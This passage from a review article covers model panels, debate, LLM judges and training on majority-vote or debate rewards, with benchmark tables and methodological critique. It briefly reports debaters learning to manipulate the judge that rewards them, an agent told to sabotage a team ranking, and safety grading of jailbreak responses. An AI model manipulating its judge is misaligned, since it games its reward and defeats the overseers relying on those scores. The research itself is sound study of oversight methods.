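Here β is a regression coefficient, not Chen's failure rate. Both q and d are measured in standard deviations, so their coefficients are comparable. The coefficient for accuracy was 1.4 times the one for diversity on MMLU, 1.7 times on MATH and 3.2 times on code. Mixing models therefore helps on MMLU if diversity rises by more than 1.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation that average accuracy falls.

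A smaller experiment gave a similar result. On MMLU, adding answers from the equally good Llama to 30 merged answers from Qwen2 7B raised accuracy by about 2 points, but adding answers from DeepSeek-Coder, which was about 5 points weaker, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Chen likewise found that a diverse group beat repeated samples when the models were equally good.

In these experiments a model merged the answers, and a merging model can ignore a poor answer. An unweighted vote counts every answer equally, so weak models probably do more harm in a vote.

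### Panels that fall short of their best member

Votes among many models often do no better than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The vote also counted every model equally, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from good weights.

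Adjusting for confidence doesn't always help much. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 models that answer questions about images. A calibrated vote scored 86.70%, compared with 86.29% for the best single model. Five of the 17 came from the Qwen2.5-VL family. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it, which the paper attributes to related models like these. Giving each family a single vote would be a simple way to stop one developer's models from dominating.

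*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four different models that answered a question, discussed it for four rounds and then took a majority vote. The researchers deliberately chose models of unequal ability, from a list running from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmarks included SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions written by experts.

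| Test | Vote without discussion | Team | Best single model | Team told whom to trust | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the team scored 28.0%, 1 point behind the best single model. It trailed the best model by 2 points or less on four of the five tests and by 10.5 on MATH-500. With only 100 questions per test, the small gaps could be due to chance. The paper's headline figure, that teams fell up to 41.1% short of their best member, compares the team's 28.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with the 47.5% that a perfect selector would have scored by picking the right model for each question.

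The vote without discussion did much worse, scoring 3.5 to 15 points below the best model. Discussion raised the vote's score by 2 to 14 points. In such unequal panels, discussion apparently lets some weak agents adopt a stronger agent's answer, as it did on Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles.

In the fifth column, the system told the team which model was best for each problem. This information comes from the answer key, so no system would have it in real use. With it, teams beat the best single model on four tests. The table only partly supports Pappu and colleagues' conclusion that the main difficulty is using an expert's knowledge rather than finding the expert. Naming the expert gained 7.2 points on average, and a perfect selector would have gained another 5.9.

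Their conclusion fits their ranking tasks better. In one, a team ranks 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and only one agent has NASA's reasons for the correct order. The teams' error was 79% higher than that agent's alone, and telling them which agent was the expert didn't help. Larger teams did worse. In one transcript, the expert explained why a heating unit should not move up the list, and another agent proposed eighth place as a compromise. This tendency to compromise also protected teams from an agent instructed to sabotage the ranking, because the others diluted its advice too.

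### What mixing changes in a debate

Mixing has improved several debate systems. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models and found they didn't reliably beat one chain-of-thought answer or self-consistency, even with more compute. Giving an agent access to the outputs of different models, which the paper calls Heter-MAD, improved the debate methods. ReConcile gained 6.8 points from its mixed panel, although part of that may come from Claude 2's greater accuracy. Both gains are relative to debate among copies of one model, so they don't show that a mixed debate would beat an equally large vote by the strongest model.

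Niu and Zhang's gain says nothing about mixing, because both debates they compared used the same three models.

Mixed panels argue more than copies of one model. In Qian's experiments on opinion questions, pairs of agents from different model families reported mild disagreement in 43.7% of replies when told to be hostile, compared with 12.0% for copies. But the mixed pairs switched to another option in only 4.8% of turns, compared with 4.1% for copies. On questions like these, any benefit from a mixed panel would have to come mostly from the agents' first answers.

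## Can a panel replace the judge that grades or trains other models?

Developers also use panels to grade other models' text and to supply rewards for training. When training questions have no answer key, the panel can answer them itself, and its majority answer serves as the key.

### How does a panel grade an output?

In the simplest design, each judge model independently gives the output a score or a verdict. A program then averages the scores or takes the majority verdict. PoLL, the panel that Verga and colleagues proposed in 2024, combined the separate verdicts of three models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku.

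Averaging scores and counting votes can produce different winners. Suppose three judges compare two essays. One gives them 9 and 3, and the other two each give them 7 and 8. The first essay wins on average score, 7.7 to 6.3, although two of the three judges prefer the second. A judge that spreads its scores widely has more influence on an average than one that gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8.

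Other panels discuss the output before giving a final verdict. ChatEval (2023) was an early example. According to *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), agents playing the general public gave initial verdicts, discussed them and then gave final ones, while critics challenged their reasoning.

To test a panel, researchers need to know which verdicts are right. If the graded text responds to a question with a known answer, a program can check the text against that answer. Otherwise, researchers compare the panel's verdicts with human ratings, which differ from person to person.

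### Grading solutions as right or wrong

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge read a question, the known answer and another model's solution, and decided whether the solution was right. Each gave 64,824 verdicts on questions from eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy |
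|---|---|
| Phi-4, alone | 89.55 |
| Best majority vote of three judges | 89.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, alone | 87.81 |
| Debate among three copies of Qwen3-4B | 87.04 |
| Best debate among different models | 84.52 |

The best vote beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 verdicts out of 64,824, but used three times as many calls. The researchers tried all ten possible three-judge panels from the top five judges, and every panel scored between 88.8% and 89.6%. They attribute this to errors the judges share. Some of those apparent errors may instead be mistakes by the program that decided which solutions were right.

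The best debate used Qwen3-4B, a weaker model than Phi-4. It scored 2.5 points below Phi-4 and 0.8 points below Qwen3-4B alone. The best debate among different models scored 3.3 points below its strongest member. In every debate, agents were told to look for errors in their own reasoning, criticise the others' and then revise. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of right or wrong gives agents little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can spread.

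How long a judge could reason mattered much more than how many judges there were. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, Qwen3-4B was right 71.4% of the time when it had to answer within ten tokens and 94.6% when it could reason first. But on mathematics, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better when limited to short answers.

A judge that is good at checking answers may be poor at scoring conversations. Phi-4 ranked first of the 16 judges on right-or-wrong verdicts but ninth on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, where its scores correlated at only 0.21 with those of two much larger models. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length, had the highest correlation, 0.57.

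### Judges that debate until their verdicts settle

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) had better results with debate in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*. Seven copies of one model gave independent verdicts, then debated for up to ten rounds. The debate ended early if all seven agreed, and otherwise finished with a majority vote.

The table shows the accuracy of a vote on the first verdicts, then the accuracy after debate. In LLMBar, the judge decides which of two responses follows an instruction better. MLLM-Judge and JudgeAnything include images, and were run with the version of the Qwen model that accepts images. TruthfulQA and BIG-Bench are sets of questions, not outputs to grade.

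| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 54.6 → 56.7 | 59.5 → 59.7 | 60.8 → 58.9 | 66.1 → 68.1 |
| LLMBar | 57.8 → 58.8 | 66.2 → 69.8 | 60.3 → 62.6 | 77.8 → 81.8 |
| MLLM-Judge | 61.6 → 62.8 | 60.9 → 60.4 | – | 68.0 → 69.3 |
| JudgeAnything | 85.0 → 85.0 | 68.4 → 67.7 | – | 83.5 → 85.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.2 → 41.6 | 62.4 → 58.5 | 53.9 → 55.3 | 72.0 → 74.3 |
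| BIG-Bench | 70.8 → 71.1 | 76.6 → 72.2 | 81.8 → 74.0 | 81.5 → 82.3 |

Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 comparisons, lost in 6 and tied in 1. Its average gain was only 0.3 points, because Llama lost 7.8 points on BIG-Bench and Qwen lost about 4 on each of the two question sets. On the four tests of judging, debate gained 1.2 points on average. Gemini, the strongest of the four models, gained on all six tests, by 2.1 points on average. Most of the individual differences are smaller than their margins of error, so Gemini's consistent gains are better evidence for debate than any one score.

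The paper's stopping rule looks at many questions at once. After each round, it counts how many of the seven judges are right on each question. It then fits a curve to these counts that allows for two groups of questions, such as one that most judges get right and one that most get wrong:

S ~ w · BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) · BB(7, α₂, β₂).

S is the number of judges that are right and w is the share of questions in the first group. BB is the beta-binomial distribution, which lets the judges' chance of being right vary from question to question within a group. From the fitted curve, the system derives F(ψ), the share of questions on which a judge's chance of being right is at most ψ. It then finds the largest change since the previous round,

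D = max |F(new) − F(old)|,

and stops the debate once D has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

The rule stopped the debates after two to eight rounds and lost at most 1.0 point compared with running all ten. But it requires labels showing which verdicts are right, so it can't run on new, unlabelled outputs. A developer could use it on a labelled sample to choose a fixed number of rounds.

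The fitted curves also show that on JudgeBench, the seven judges' first verdicts were spread out, but after two rounds usually either all seven were right or all seven were wrong. Unanimity in such a panel is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

### Does debate make judges more biased?

Ma and colleagues tested whether debate makes verdicts more sensitive to irrelevant changes in the prompt. They swapped the two answers, lengthened one of them, added a claim that most people preferred one, or told the judge to reason about the task first. The consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after such a change.

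In the debates, one model judged the two answers, and a second model, which was encouraged to disagree, criticised its verdict. The first model then gave the final verdict, so there was no vote. The table shows how consistent the verdicts on MT-Bench were when the order of the answers was swapped.

| Judge | Critic | Before debate | After one round | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
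| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1's 32B Qwen version | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1's 32B Qwen version | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Consistency fell after the first round for all nine pairings and all four kinds of change, and later rounds didn't restore it. The researchers conclude that debate amplifies bias.

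The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because consistency also falls when verdicts become more random. Suppose an unbiased judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two of its verdicts on the same pair will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If a critic confuses the judge and lowers its accuracy to 80%, that probability falls to 0.68, even though the judge still has no preference for either position. The consistency formula doesn't correct for verdicts that would have changed if the same prompt had been run again. Whether the drop comes from position bias or randomness, the verdicts become less reliable.

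Results were better in another design, in which several models judged the answers independently and a further model, the meta-judge, read their verdicts and wrote its own. With GPT-4o-mini as meta-judge and four verdicts, consistency under swapping rose from 0.79 to 0.85 on the study's second dataset. Across all designs and biases, meta-judges were slightly less consistent than single judges, typically by less than two points.

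### Grading harmful responses

Debate helped much more in a study of safety grading, *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). Lin, Shen and colleagues collected 11,100 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to produce harmful content. People scored each response from 1 (safe) to 10 (dangerous).

The system first filters out clear refusals and chooses five safety concerns that fit the case. A critic then argues that the response is harmful, a defender argues that it is not, and a judge agent reads the exchange and gives the score. The system therefore still has a judge, but it is cheap to run because all three agents are copies of one small model. The table shows agreement with the human labels for Qwen3-14B, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa).

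| Rounds of debate | Kappa | Cost per 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | $1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | $2.87 |
| 2 | 0.714 | $3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | $4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | $4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | $4.66 |
| GPT-4o, one call | 0.759 | $9.03 |

Three rounds of debate cost 3.3 times as much as none and raised kappa by 0.16. About three quarters of that gain came from the first round, and agreement fell slightly after the third. GPT-4o agreed with people a little more often than the panel did but cost more than twice as much at mid-2025 prices.

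The labelling may have favoured GPT-4o. The researchers sent a response for further human review if the scores from the first human rater, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model differed by more than two points. The reviewers didn't see the models' scores, but human errors that GPT-4o shared were less likely to be reviewed.

The comparison of rounds doesn't include a vote over several independent verdicts with the same number of calls, so part of the gain could come from the extra calls. Still, debaters have more to discuss in this task than when they check an answer against a known one. Whether a story or a role-play contains usable instructions for harm depends on details that a single reading can miss, and the critic and defender each have a reason to quote them.

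### People and models as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and model judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Their debates follow the proposal by Irving and colleagues, in which judges read an argument between two stronger debaters. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. The judges chose a statement and gave their confidence both before and after reading the debate.

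The researchers designed the experiments so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. The 507 human participants already held their beliefs, while a system prompt assigned a true or false belief to each judge in the model panels.

Panel members either voted independently or discussed the debate first. The weighted vote used the judges' stated confidence, and the model panels used a method adapted from ReConcile. The rows for individual verdicts show the average accuracy of the panel's members.

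| Judges and method | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |
| People, individual verdicts | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority vote | 50.5 | 53.8 | – |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 52.5 | 55.3 | – |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, weighted vote | 63.1 | 62.1 | – |
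| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, individual verdicts | 50.5 | 50.9 | 48.1 |
| Seven judges from different models, individual verdicts | 61.3 | 58.3 | 64.3 |

The human weighted vote improved by 19.5 points, but most of that came from reading the debate. After the debate, individual participants in the pooled data were right 61.3% of the time. A majority vote added 1.2 points, and weighting the votes added another 2.8. The two voting scores correspond to 45 and 47 correct groups out of 72, so the weights produced a net gain of two groups.

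The human judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. After the debate, only 27.6% of them rated their confidence at 85 out of 100 or higher, and 75.0% of that group were right.

None of the voting methods produced a significant gain for the model judges. Their scores were low partly because, in half of the panels, most judges were instructed to hold the false belief. If every judge followed its instructions, a majority vote would be right exactly half the time. Without such instructions, as in ordinary grading, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance.

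Discussion among copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not help, and forcing three copies to agree lowered the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs. In the seven-judge panels of different models, the pattern reversed and discussion raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Those judges also had different personas, so the mix of models may not be the only reason for the gain. Carro and colleagues did not test a vote without discussion in mixed panels.

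### From a majority answer to a reward

Reinforcement learning usually needs an answer key or a model that scores outputs. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced both with a majority vote. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. The loop has four steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times.
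2. A program takes the most common answer as the label.
3. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1 and all others get 0.
4. A training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely, using 32 of the 64 samples, and the updated model starts again.

The main experiments used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each reward with the others for the same question. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the answer's advantage is

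Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In the treasure-chest example from the first section, five samples gave 595, 560, 595, 225 and 595. The mean reward is 0.6, so each 595 has an advantage of 0.82, while 560 and 225 each have an advantage of −1.22. If three samples had made the emerald mistake, training would have made 560 more likely.

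The table shows the accuracy of a single call before and after training. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition. The models trained separately on each test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
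| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The two models with the largest gains on MATH-500 had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of their improvement may come from learning to give a complete, readable answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which were already trained to follow instructions, gained less but still improved on all four tests.

Zuo and colleagues found that a model trained on labels from its own majority vote can score higher in a single call than the original model's majority vote. The labels improve as the model does, and what it learns on one question can help with another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on tests other than the one it had trained on.

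Even a wrong label can give mostly correct rewards. Suppose 30% of the samples share a wrong answer, 10% are right and the other 60% give scattered wrong answers. The shared wrong answer becomes the label, so the 30% wrongly get a reward of 1 and the 10% wrongly get 0, but the other 60% correctly get 0. Training then discourages many wrong answers but also reinforces the most common one.

The method uses a lot of compute if the only aim is to answer the test questions. On AIME it made 80 passes over the problems and generated 5,120 answers to each one, while a vote over the original model's samples would need only 64. Training is worth the compute if the improved model then answers many other questions.

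### Training on the results of debates

In TTRL, the model generates each sample without access to the others. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) takes the label from a debate instead. Its method, Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA), has three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and answer again. A majority vote then divides the final responses into those that support the winning answer and those that don't.

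The researchers tried four ways to train on this division. The model can imitate the majority's responses, earn a reward for matching the majority's answer, or be trained with one of two preference methods, DPO or KTO. Both raise the probability of the majority's full responses and lower that of the minority's. Imitation alone helped little. The preference methods usually gave the largest gains, though Phi 4B did best on MATH when trained with the reward.

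The table shows accuracy before training and after the best of the last three methods.

| Model | MATH, single call | MATH, debate | GSM8K, single call | GSM8K, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | 7.7 → 23.5 | 32.4 → 46.5 | 23.0 → 45.1 | 49.6 → 63.1 |
| Llama 3B | 27.9 → 40.7 | 37.8 → 52.9 | 57.3 → 65.8 | 65.6 → 73.1 |
| Phi 4B | 34.6 → 37.4 | 44.4 → 49.9 | 67.3 → 76.9 | 79.6 → 84.7 |
| Llama 8B | 22.9 → 46.0 | 32.8 → 59.7 | 57.9 → 77.4 | 74.0 → 81.9 |

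For the two Llama models, one call after training beat a whole debate before it. For Qwen and Phi, the debate was still better.

The starting scores are surprisingly low. Another study of debate training, described below, measured 46.7% on MATH and 81.7% on GSM8K for Llama 8B before any training, which is about what the model scored after MACA training. The same is true of the 3B model on MATH. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, stored the models at reduced precision and sampled quite randomly, so much of the gain may come from the models learning to cope with these conditions. But they report that the improvements persist without the token limit and the reduced precision.

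That other study is Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*. Three agents debate with the same kind of prompt as in SLMJury. If they don't reach consensus, a majority vote supplies the answer. One model then trains with GRPO on the reward

2m + 0.5f + 0.5e^(−L/120),

where m is 1 if its answer matches the panel's and 0 otherwise, f measures whether it follows the required format, and L is its length in tokens. Matching the panel matters most. A 120-token answer earns only 0.18 for brevity. The trained model then replaces its earlier version in the panel, and the process can repeat.

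The table shows published scores averaged over six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. GSM-Plus is a harder variant of GSM8K, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions.

| Test | Original model, one call | Three-agent debate | Trained model, one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.8 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| GSM-Plus | 57.6 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| MATH | 57.0 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
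| ARC-Challenge | 80.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 30.9 | 32.4 |

A single call to the trained model did at least as well as the debate on every test. The developer runs the debates only once, during training. In the worked case from the section on compute, a debate uses 9,900 tokens and a single call uses 500. Running 8,000 such debates would take 79 million tokens, or fewer if some ended early. Not counting the training itself, the developer would save that many tokens after about 8,400 questions by using single calls instead of debates.

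Some of the benefit may not depend on discussion. A model trained on every question scored 4.4 points higher on GSM-Plus than one trained only on the questions that the agents had disagreed on and then debated. The gain may come partly from having more questions, but it shows that those with immediate agreement were useful too.

Srivastava and colleagues got better results training with GRPO than with DPO, by 4.6 to 5.2 points on GSM-Plus, while Samanta and colleagues usually got better results with DPO. The two studies used different models, token limits and rewards, so neither result establishes which method is better.

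### When the majority is wrong

A reward for agreement doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. A model that answered 0 to every question would get the full reward because its answers would always match. The GRPO formula also makes this state hard to leave, because once all samples for a question give the same answer, every reward equals the average, the advantages are zero and that question no longer changes the model.

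*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of wrong labels: chance, when a limited number of samples happens to favour an answer other than the model's most common one, and bias, when the model's most common answer is itself wrong.

More samples reduce the error from chance but can increase the error from bias. By Condorcet's jury theorem, when each vote is usually wrong, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that the bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision. Their method addresses only chance, by making smaller updates on questions where the vote looks unreliable. It matched or beat the strongest earlier method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

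*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the bias with a popular wrong answer that earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote in each round of training. The paper proposes checking answers with an external tool, so that a popular mistake does not necessarily become the label. This adds evidence from outside the vote, but it works only where a tool can test the answer.

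*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority vote discards too much information. If 30 of 64 samples give one answer and 28 give another, the second gets the same reward of 0 as an answer that appeared once. The paper bases the reward on the whole distribution of answers. This can give a common minority answer some reward, but it doesn't determine which of the two answers is right.

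The training studies show some signs of these problems. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before TTRL and none after it, but a change that small could be chance. Srivastava and colleagues found that a second round of training raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points for the models they tracked and often lowered it. Their 1.5B model lost 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on GSM-Plus, and they warn that small models could collapse. Sampling less randomly in the second round reduced the losses. This suggests that the model had been drifting too far from its earlier version, but it doesn't show that wrong majority answers caused the drift.

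Training on agreement can also hide errors. Several systems described earlier use disagreement among samples to find uncertain questions, but this training makes samples agree whether they are right or wrong. A developer would need some labelled questions to notice that agreement was rising while accuracy was not.

A different weakness of a judge's reward is that the trained model can learn to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of training through debate with a judge. In one, Wells and colleagues found that a weaker judge's rewards improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to manipulate the judge. In the other, Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate reduced such exploitation compared with ordinary training on a model's feedback.
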